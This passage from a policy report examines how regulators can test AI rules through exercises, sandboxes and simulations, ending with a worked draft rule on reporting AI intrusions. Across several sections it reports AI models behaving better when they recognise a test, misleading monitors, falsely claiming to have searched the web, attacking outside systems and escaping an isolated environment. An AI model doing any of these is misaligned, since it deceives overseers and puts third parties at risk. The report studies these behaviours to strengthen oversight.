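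The players' decisions are weaker evidence, because no player will lose a job or a customer over them. A few games also can't show which of two drafts works better. Suppose eight teams play the same crisis, four under each draft, and all four teams with the new draft suspend the agent soon enough, but only one team with the old draft does. Even if the drafts worked equally well, five successes would split this unevenly by chance about one time in seven.

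Supervisors can find some gaps without running an exercise. *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Sweden's financial supervisor surveyed 50 financial firms and found weaknesses in their continuity, crisis and recovery plans. Exercises are more useful for testing whether people can carry out a plan that looks complete on paper.

### Rehearsing influenza before Covid

The UK and the US both held large pandemic exercises shortly before Covid-19, so their findings can be compared with a real emergency.

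Exercise Cygnus lasted three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from ministries, the health service, prisons and local emergency services. In the scenario, Britain was seven weeks into an influenza pandemic that would kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. Public Health England, which ran the exercise, concluded in its *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) that the country's plans and capability were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. The report listed 22 lessons. For example, local officials had doubted that social care could look after all the patients hospitals planned to discharge. In the month from 17 March 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, many of them without a Covid test.

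The government had acted on some of the lessons. It set up a board to improve readiness and drafted an emergency bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. But the board did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for a possible departure from the EU without a deal. Only eight of the 22 lessons had led to completed work by the time Covid arrived.

The UK's Covid-19 inquiry, in its first report, *The Resilience and Preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its strategy dated from 2011 and aimed to cope with influenza, not to stop it spreading. Cygnus could not expose this weakness because its scenario began in week seven, so no player had to decide whether to trace contacts or try to contain the first cases. Alice, a much smaller exercise in February 2016, had dealt with MERS, a coronavirus,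 and raised both quarantine and contact tracing. The government did not build the capacity to do either on a large scale.

Crimson Contagion, a larger exercise that the US health department ran from January to August 2019, involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, leading to a projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the US. *The New York Times* obtained the draft findings and described them in *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded* (Sanger, Lipton and colleagues, 2020). Federal agencies had disagreed about who was in charge, states did not know whom to ask for supplies, and the country could not make enough masks or ventilators.

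All three problems returned within months. The health department led the Covid response until mid-March 2020, when the federal disaster agency took over, and states bid against one another for masks. In 2022 GAO, the audit agency that had examined OFHEO's stress test, added the health department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk programmes, partly because roles were unclear. White House officials told *The New York Times* that the exercise had led to one legal change. This was an executive order to improve influenza vaccines, which was little help against a coronavirus.

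The findings about organisations therefore held up much better than the preparations for a particular disease. Confusion about who is in charge does the same damage whatever the virus, but the British stockpile was built for influenza and contained no gowns. The Coronavirus Act made it easier to recruit health workers and register deaths, while England's lockdown rules were made under a public health law from 1984.

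South Korea was luckier with its scenario. On 17 December 2019, its disease control agency rehearsed an outbreak in which a family caught an unknown pneumonia on a trip to China. The experts taking part worked out how to identify and test for such a disease, and used those methods when the first suspected patient appeared in January, as Reuters reported in *South Korea emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment* (2020). South Korea had suffered a deadly MERS outbreak in 2015, so the exercise doesn't fully explain its fast start.

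### Rehearsals for an AI crisis

Role-play about AI began as a way to explore long-term strategy. In Intelligence Rising, players lead governments and AI companies through several years of competition to build very powerful systems. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games. In those games, races tended to destabilise the simulated world, good outcomes usually required cooperation between rivals, and weak cybersecurity often determined the outcome. These patterns are plausible, but the facilitators also designed the game and told players the results of their actions, so cybersecurity, for example, would look important if the rules made it easy to steal a rival's model.

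Newer exercises are shorter and closer to an official's job. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise at RAND called Robot Insurgency. Players took the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council. They first faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were still spreading.

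Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI agent, so they could not settle on a plan until they knew who was responsible. They also found that the government had no plan for tracking down compromised systems and shutting them off, and that private companies held much of the expertise it would need. The Hugging Face breach the following summer raised the same problem of attribution on a much smaller scale.

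The European exercises are closer to the problems a regulator faces. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the government could no longer limit the damage by putting pressure on one company.

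Officials in these sessions had no agreed threshold for when a series of AI incidents becomes a national crisis, and spent time debating that instead of responding. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company, which gave officials a reason to hesitate that the simulated regulators in the earlier models did not have.

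Shamir and colleagues list the players' priorities, including escalation thresholds agreed in advance, technical staff who can evaluate models, and the use of public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. The list deserves some caution, because people in a simulated crisis will naturally ask for more staff and information when they don't have to pay for either. It is easier to verify that an escalation threshold is missing, because an official can check whether one exists.

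Most of these scenarios involve cyberattacks, and a government that rehearses only those may be badly prepared for an AI agent that mismanages hospital appointments unnoticed for six months. Some exercises cover other incidents. For another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise in which ambiguous intelligence suggests that a leading laboratory may have lost control of its AI.

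### Handbooks, playbooks and laws

Finance ministries have the most regular programme of exercises. In 2024 the G7 simulated a cyberattack on the financial systems of all its members, with 23 financial authorities and some private companies taking part, according to the Banque de France. The U.S. Treasury says that the next exercise, in May 2026, tested improvements identified in earlier ones. The lessons from Cygnus were never tested in a follow-up exercise.

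In June 2026 the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to address the rapid progress of frontier AI together with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies (G7, 2026). On 16 October Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced that ministers had approved tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models. A Japanese official told Reuters that the G7 would use the results to test existing procedures and revise crisis handbooks. Colliander adds that private financial firms may join, depending on the scenario. Officials had not set a date by 17 October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

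A handbook can help officials use the powers they have, but giving them a missing power takes a new law. American exercises have had similar results. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held the first federal tabletop exercise on AI, at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. It did not disclose the scenario, which is normal practice according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). After a second exercise that year, CISA published a playbook in January 2025 for sharing information about AI security incidents, which companies follow voluntarily. None of these AI exercises is known to have changed a binding rule.

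AI companies are also rehearsing, with future laws in mind. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many industry insiders told Curi they expect a major event within six to 12 months.

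The planning concentrates on educating members of Congress. Executives think regulation can't pass now, but they want to influence the laws politicians turn to after a disaster. The Coronavirus Act suggests this strategy is sensible. Ministers introduced it on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later because officials had drafted much of it before the pandemic. Whoever has a bill ready when a crisis begins has a big advantage. A regulator that discovers in an exercise that it lacks a power should therefore draft the clause straight away, test its wording on invented incidents and keep it ready. If it waits, the only finished text may come from the companies it would regulate.

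### Draft rules tried on real companies

Exercises mostly test how governments respond, while policy prototyping tests how firms respond to a draft rule by having them comply with it before it becomes law.

The best-known programme is Open Loop, which Meta founded and funds. In its first European trial, ten AI companies assessed the risks of their own products by following a prototype law and a guidebook. The trial's report, *AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021), recommended that the law identify high-risk AI through a procedure each company follows rather than a fixed list. Three months later, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that used a list to identify high-risk AI.

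Open Loop then had about 50 companies judge requirements in the proposed Act. Andrade and Zarra (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Act: A Policy Prototyping Experiment*, report that participants found most of them clear and feasible. One exception was the requirement that data used to train and test high-risk systems be "free of errors and complete", which hardly any large data set is. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". Many others had made the same objection, so the trial may not have influenced the change.

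Meta has an obvious stake in the rules its programme tests. This matters more when judging a general preference for letting companies assess themselves than when judging a finding that any engineer can check, such as the one about error-free data.

For *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to sort 106 AI systems used in business into the risk categories of the draft EU AI Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. The European Commission had expected 5% to 15% across the whole market.

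appliedAI did not draw its systems at random from the market, which weakens that comparison. The 40% figure is more useful, because if specialists with time to study the draft could not classify 42 real systems, many companies would struggle too. The unclear cases also showed which parts of the draft caused trouble, such as those on critical infrastructure and employment. The final Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, including those that perform a narrow procedural task, and requires the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples. As with Open Loop, it is hard to know how much the trial contributed to these provisions.

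### Who volunteers

Firms that join a trial are rarely typical. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many of 100 firms could file a full incident report within 72 hours. It invites them all to a drill, and 60 accept:

| | Firms | Could meet the deadline | Volunteers | Volunteers who meet it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well prepared | 60 | 54 | 50 | 45 |
| Poorly prepared | 40 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 66 (66%) | 60 | 48 (80%) |

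The drill makes the deadline look easier to meet than it is. If the regulator can tell which firms are poorly prepared, it can correct the result by weighting each group by its share of the industry, which gives 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%. This assumes that the ten poorly prepared volunteers resemble the 30 that stayed away, which is doubtful because the worst-prepared firms have the most to hide.

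When a trial asks for opinions instead of measuring performance, the bias can run the other way. A company that expects its answers to influence the law has a reason to call every requirement unclear or expensive. Regulators should therefore prefer tasks to questionnaires. A company can easily tick a box saying that 72 hours is too short, but it is harder to exaggerate how long a one-page form takes while an observer watches.

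### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox goes further than a drill, because a firm tries a new product on real customers for a limited time under the regulator's supervision. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened an influential one for financial companies in 2016. According to its *Regulatory Sandbox Lessons Learned Report* (2017), the FCA received 146 applications in the first two rounds and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test. About 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first round were moving towards a wider launch.

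The FCA had chosen firms that were ready to test and likely to benefit consumers, so many might have succeeded without the sandbox. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) reduced this problem by using differences in when firms entered. After entering, firms raised about 15% more capital than comparable firms that had not entered. This is good evidence that sandboxes help firms attract investors, but it doesn't show whether customers were safer or the rules got better.

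The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, and lists learning about regulation among the sandboxes' aims. Spain started early, choosing 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025, and drew on the work to write a set of compliance guides. Guides like these are a realistic result, because a regulator can explain a provision better after watching 12 companies struggle with it.

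A sandbox is much less suitable for testing whether firms report incidents honestly. Under the Act, a participant that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the rules, though it remains liable for harm to others. Because participants don't fear a fine and a supervisor is watching, they may report nearly every incident, which would be weak evidence of how the same firms would behave a year later.

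The volunteer problem is easier to avoid with laws on frontier AI, because few companies train models large enough to be covered. Before New York's 72-hour rule takes effect in January 2027, the state could ask all of them to take part in a drill and name any that refuse. It would send each company the same fictional breakout scenario on an unannounced day, starting with a line in an engineer's log, and time every step until a usable report arrived. If two companies spent most of the 72 hours arguing over whether they "reasonably believed" an incident had occurred, the state would know to explain that phrase first.

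## Pitfalls in simulating AI oversight, and safeguards

A drill in January 2027 would show New York how quickly today's developers can report a breakout. It would show much less about 2028, when the companies will have different models and know what to expect from the drill. Banks and mortgage companies caused their regulators similar trouble, but AI adds further difficulties because models change within months and can detect when they are being tested, and the few companies that make them hold most of the data a regulator needs.

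### Numbers that go out of date

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published previously private figures for the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Cotra and Denain (2026), at METR, fitted a trend to the figures for 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

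Suppose a regulator ties the incident rate of Brackwater's hospital agents to the ability of the underlying model, and used to refit its simulation once a year. If incident rates sped up as much as loss did, the same accuracy would now require a refit every 51 days. More generally, if a rate doubles every T months and the regulator can tolerate an error of a factor k, it has to refit every

T × log₂ k months.

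A rate that doubles every six months is 25% off in less than two months.

Loss may be a poor measure of AI progress, however. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A simulation calibrated on loss would have treated the models in each comparison as almost equally capable.

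Other measures for 2026 also differ. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that loss shows a break but two capability indices do not. To explain the gap, METR suggests that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The choice of data matters even more when estimating the length of task an agent can complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

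It is also unclear whether the fast phase will last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that two years of delayed pretraining work at OpenAI produced results all at once. If so, one refit might be enough for a while, but if AI is speeding up the research itself, the regulator will have to keep refitting. Mowshowitz mentions a third possibility, that the break is partly an artefact of a small data set, though he doubts it.

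A fixed calendar suits none of these cases well, so the regulator should also refit whenever a developer changes the underlying model, an agent gains new powers, or reports reach twice the forecast. But a refit needs data from after the change. The regulator needs around 15 incidents to estimate an incident rate to within about 50% either way, and collecting them would take about five years at the earlier example's 2.88 reports a year. Agents' logs would supply data faster, although it is hard to say how much faster for severe incidents. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure, so the regulator may not notice the change that should trigger a refit.

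### Models that recognise a test

A regulator could try to estimate a new agent's incident rate by testing it before release. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test record as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's series, the newest model did best.

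Suppose an agent misbehaves in a share r of real tasks. It recognises a share q of the tests, and in those it misbehaves a times as often as usual. The tests then give a rate of

r × (1 − q + qa).

If an agent recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves a tenth as often in them, the estimate of how often it misbehaves is about five times too low. But if the agent concludes that it can't hurt anyone in a simulation, it might misbehave three times as often in those tests, and the estimate would be 2.8 times too high.

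Trends in misbehaviour are hard to interpret when agents can recognise tests. Suppose an old agent and a new one both misbehave in 10% of real tasks. The old one never recognises a test, while the new one recognises 80% of them and behaves perfectly in those. Measured misbehaviour falls from 10% to 2% with no improvement in real use. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in their work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Anthropic's newer models took fewer unsanctioned actions than Mythos 5 did, but they also suspected a test more often, and the researchers could not tell how much of the decrease came from better behaviour. They excluded another company's model from part of the analysis because it so often concluded that it was in a simulation.

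Researchers still dispute how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Counting such statements from models can't settle the dispute, because a model may recognise a test without saying so, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes.

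OpenAI has tried a promising safeguard, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which gave a forecast for each kind. After release, the team graded real traffic in the same way. A detector classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The share for simulated conversations was much closer to that for real ones.

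The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the true rates, but one was 21 times too low. It predicted that a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. They did better for the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by half or more, which a regulator most needs to know about.

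Simulation is poor at finding rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Simulation is also harder to apply to agents, because their actions depend on files and websites that the tester has to imitate. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests running agents on the same tasks in real and test environments. If an agent suspects a test only in the test environment, something in that environment is revealing the test.

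### Averages that hide one firm

A simulation can contain thousands of hypothetical developers, but only a few companies build frontier models. If a tenth of the hypothetical developers hide serious incidents and the rest report them, the simulation predicts that the regulator will hear of 90%. With five real developers that have equal numbers of incidents, the true share can be 100%, 80% or 60%, but not 90%. If each of the five has a one-in-ten chance of hiding its incidents, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If only one does, and it runs 60% of all agents, the regulator hears of only 40% of incidents.

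Industry trends can mislead in the same way. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, discusses an index of the best models' capabilities that began rising about twice as fast in 2024. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Improvement in Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025. A regulator that applied the industry's trend to each developer would have expected too much of Anthropic's models in 2024.

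The remedy is to simulate each real developer separately and report the results for each. The modeller can also have each simulated developer in turn stop reporting incidents, to see whose silence would hurt the regulator most. This shows which developer to audit first, but it can't show whether that developer would really stay silent. Nobody can validate a model of one developer's honesty against a large sample, and the list of developers will change. A developer may also object to a government simulation that portrays it as hiding incidents.

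### One AI in several roles

Suppose Brackwater's agent runs on a language model, and the regulator uses the same model to play Brackwater's engineer and to judge whether an incident was serious. If the model classifies 400 cancellations as a routine way to clear a backlog, the agent makes them, the simulated engineer sees nothing odd, and the judge records no incident. Two checks that each miss 20% of incidents would together miss 4% if they were independent, but still 20% if they had the same blind spot.

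Testers often grade a model with itself or a related model because there are few capable alternatives. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5, and also used Opus 5 to run the scenarios and classify the results. Williams and colleagues graded GPT-5.4 with an earlier GPT-5 model. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru kept the judge in their simulated governments separate from the models playing officials, so that no model assessed its own conduct.

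A separate judge helps but is not neutral. Li and colleagues found that all the judges they compared considered conversations written by Claude models more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Judges showed little preference for their own model family, so swapping the judge would not have removed the bias. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that an agent that talks itself into believing a harmful action is acceptable can also mislead a monitor, which is a further risk for a judge that reads the agent's reasoning.

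Regulators should run the whole simulation with models from several developers to check whether the result depends on the model. The results may differ enormously. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes Emergence World, a simulated town where language models vote and make laws. From the same start, some models produced stable government by discussion, while in at least one case the entire population died. Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies train them on much of the same text. People should therefore also judge a random sample of the simulated incidents, though they will have time to read only a small share.

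### Data that the regulated firms hold

A company can distort a simulation without falsifying anything, by supplying only some of its records. Suppose half of Brackwater's 100 million yearly tasks take place at hospitals where the agent asks a clerk first, and it causes one incident per 10 million tasks there. At the other hospitals, it causes one per two million. The true total is 5 + 25 = 30 incidents a year. If Brackwater supplies records only from the first group, the regulator applies the lower rate to all 100 million tasks and forecasts 10.

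AI companies already limit what outsiders may publish about them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on unusually deep access to the company. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its explanation was reasonable: the details could help other developers move faster. But readers cannot check the reasoning behind METR's conclusions, and anyone building a simulation from the published report would have to guess the missing numbers.

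The companies also influence which measure of progress a regulator might use. Pachocki wants shared safety limits based partly on loss. Kaplan responded by sharing Anthropic's figures, but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Both arguments deserve attention, but they come from companies that the limit would bind.

Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that is public, so outsiders can use it too. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still useful for comparing models. However, WildChat contains ordinary chats, and there is no evidence that a similar collection would work for agents that cancel appointments.

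The regulator can protect itself by using a legal power to demand records and drawing its own random sample, instead of accepting the company's selection. It could also follow METR, whose agreement let it say if Anthropic had removed evidence, and which published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The regulator would still depend on the company's engineers to explain what the records mean, and some of its own staff may hope to work for the company later.

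### False reassurance

A passed test can lead a regulator to overlook a danger that the test could not detect. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a draft rule has a serious flaw, and its test finds 60% of such flaws. If the draft passes, the chance of a flaw falls only to

0.3 × 0.4 / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%.

For a kind of flaw that the test can't find at all, passing tells the regulator nothing.

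Narrow confidence intervals can make a simulation look more reliable than it is. If 2% of 10,000 simulated breakouts go undetected, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7% to 2.3%. With a million runs, it shrinks to a tenth of that width, even if the assumed chance of noticing a breakout is completely wrong. *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026), a simulation study based on the Hugging Face breach, correctly states that its intervals measure only simulation error. A regulator should print such a statement beside every interval, along with a list of what the simulation leaves out, though neither precaution will help with dangers nobody has thought of.

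### When to stop testing

A regulator that takes all these precautions could test a draft for years. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue against waiting in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies disclose selectively and some harms are hard to measure. Evidence of safety can also be deceptive. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes helped engineers dismiss warnings. Casper and colleagues add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. An AI company could delay regulation in the same way by asking for more simulations.

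They base their main argument on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how developers do it. They say a lack of evidence can justify postponing a ban but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They recommend 15 process measures, including incident reporting.

Others fear that an untested rule could do damage. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence and science. Bommasani and colleagues, quoted by Casper and colleagues, want a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to estimates of extreme AI risk because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions". That objection applies equally to a simulation used to argue that a rule is unnecessary.

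The two sides disagree less about reporting duties than they seem to, since a duty to report commits a government to much less than a ban does. Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the drawbacks, though. They call the burden of some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible, but a small agency has to read it all. A government may also struggle to amend a bad rule once it is law.

A rough calculation shows how long a test is worth waiting for. Let p be the chance of a serious flaw, d the chance that the test finds it, L the loss the flaw would cause, and c the cost of each month without the rule. The longest worthwhile delay is

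p × d × L / c months.

With p = 0.3, d = 0.6 and c = $1 million, testing a reporting rule is worth a delay of less than a month if a flawed rule would cost $5 million before the regulator corrected it. Testing a licensing rule is worth a delay of 18 months if a flawed rule would cost $100 million. All these numbers are guesses, and the cost of delay is the hardest to estimate because it includes incidents that nobody will ever hear about. Still, the calculation supports adopting a simple reporting duty early and testing extensions to it while it is in force, provided the regulator can amend it in practice.

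### A testing procedure

These pitfalls suggest seven steps for a test:

1. State the decision, and write down which result would change it.
2. Fix the scenarios and the scoring before anyone runs the simulation, and leave a copy with an outside body.
3. Hold back some real incidents, and use them to check the finished draft.
4. Run rival models that disagree about how firms behave and how fast AI changes.
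5. Pay outsiders to find ways round the rule.
6. Publish the forecasts, and later publish the misses.
7. Set a date on which the result expires.

Parts of this procedure have worked in practice. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, and published the forecast that was 21 times too low. However, they updated their method after the model's release, so the forecast was not perfectly clean. The procedure makes the choice of scenarios and models visible, but otherwise does little to stop a regulator that wants a particular answer.

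### A draft reporting rule

Suppose a state adopts the following duty:

> A developer must report to the state within 72 hours when it, or anyone testing a model for it, has reason to believe that the model has entered another organisation's computer system without permission.

The state is considering a wider version that adds "or has tried to". It puts the narrow version into force at once and allows ten weeks to test the wider one.

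The office that receives the reports can read 20 a month. Before the test, it states that it will adopt the wider version in full unless any model predicts more than 20 reports a month within a year. If one does, developers will report failed attempts in a monthly summary.

A deadline and a definition for a simulated reporting rule are hard to copy from existing rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents and found that their deadlines were not comparable. Rules for particular industries also left unclear what counts as a serious incident caused by a general-purpose model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) offers a reporting template, but only as a starting point.

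**The scenarios and the backtest.** One team writes 60 invented incidents, marks those it wants reported, and deposits the list with the state auditor. An outside team holds back three incidents from 2026 that the drafters did not consider:

| Incident | Narrow version | Wider version |
|---|---|---|
| In May, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. | Report | Report |
| In July, during a test at AISI, a Claude model tried to attack the software project of a person who had nothing to do with the test. | No report | Unclear |
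| In April, an early Mythos model told to escape an isolated system went further and found a way to reach the wider internet. | No report | No report |

The July incident exposes two mistakes in the draft. Its target was a private person, but the draft mentions only organisations. AISI was testing the model as a government body, not "for" Anthropic, so the 72 hours might not have started until AISI told the company. The drafters change the wording to "anyone else's computer system" and "anyone testing a model with its agreement". The draft doesn't cover the April incident at all, because the model attacked nobody. If the state wants such escapes reported, it needs another clause, and new held-back incidents to test it on.

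Three incidents are far too few to estimate how often the rule fails. All three were also disclosed, and according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), companies worried about their reputations will probably continue to withhold others. The state should therefore keep testing the rule on incidents that come to light after the draft is finished, especially those that auditors find.

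Suppose three rival models all start with 40 successful intrusions and 200 failed attempts a year. In the first, developers report 80% of the intrusions and half of the attempts. In the second, one developer accounts for 60% of the intrusions and 60% of the attempts, and it reports nothing. In the third, reporting rates are the same as in the first, but intrusions and attempts double every six months.

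| Model | Reports in the first year, narrow version | Reports in the first year, wider version | Wider version exceeds 20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady industry | 32 | 132 | Never |
| Silent leader | 13 | 53 | Never |
| Rapid growth | 69 | 286 | In the sixth month |

The third model meets the office's condition, so failed attempts go into a monthly summary. The second model shows that neither version distinguishes a safe industry from one that isn't reporting its problems, so the state adds a yearly audit of randomly chosen logs from every developer.

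The office pays outside lawyers and security researchers for every reading of the rule that would let a developer keep secret an incident the office wants reported. One lawyer suggests that a developer could delete its logs after a week, so that it never has "reason to believe" anything. This is plausible, since Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice warning companies about the risks of putting dangers in writing. In response, the drafters require developers to keep logs for a year. A security researcher then notices that a company could bury one alarming attempt among 150 trivial ones in a monthly summary, so the drafters restore the 72-hour deadline for any attempt that the developer's safeguards failed to stop.

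The lawyers also warn that developers will report less if each report can lead to a fine. One Indian proposal addresses this with a national incident database in which reports carry no threat of penalty, and another recommends a tolerant approach to financial firms that report in good faith. The state could promise not to fine developers on the basis of their own prompt reports, while keeping a heavy penalty for concealment, but this would weaken the incentive to prevent intrusions.

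Before the first reports arrive, the office publishes the number of intrusion reports each model predicts for the first six months. The steady-industry model predicts 16, the silent-leader model six and the rapid-growth model 23. If only six arrive, the office publishes that the steady-industry model failed, because the chance of six or fewer reports under that model is about 0.4%. Six reports would fit the silent-leader model, but they would also fit an industry with far fewer intrusions than anyone assumed, so the office has to use the audit of logs to determine which explanation is right.

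The test result expires after six months, or earlier if a developer releases a model that can do much more than the last one. If the office has not repeated the test by then, it should stop citing the result as evidence that the rule works. Developers must keep reporting after the result expires, because a reporting duty with an end date would give them a reason to wait it out.
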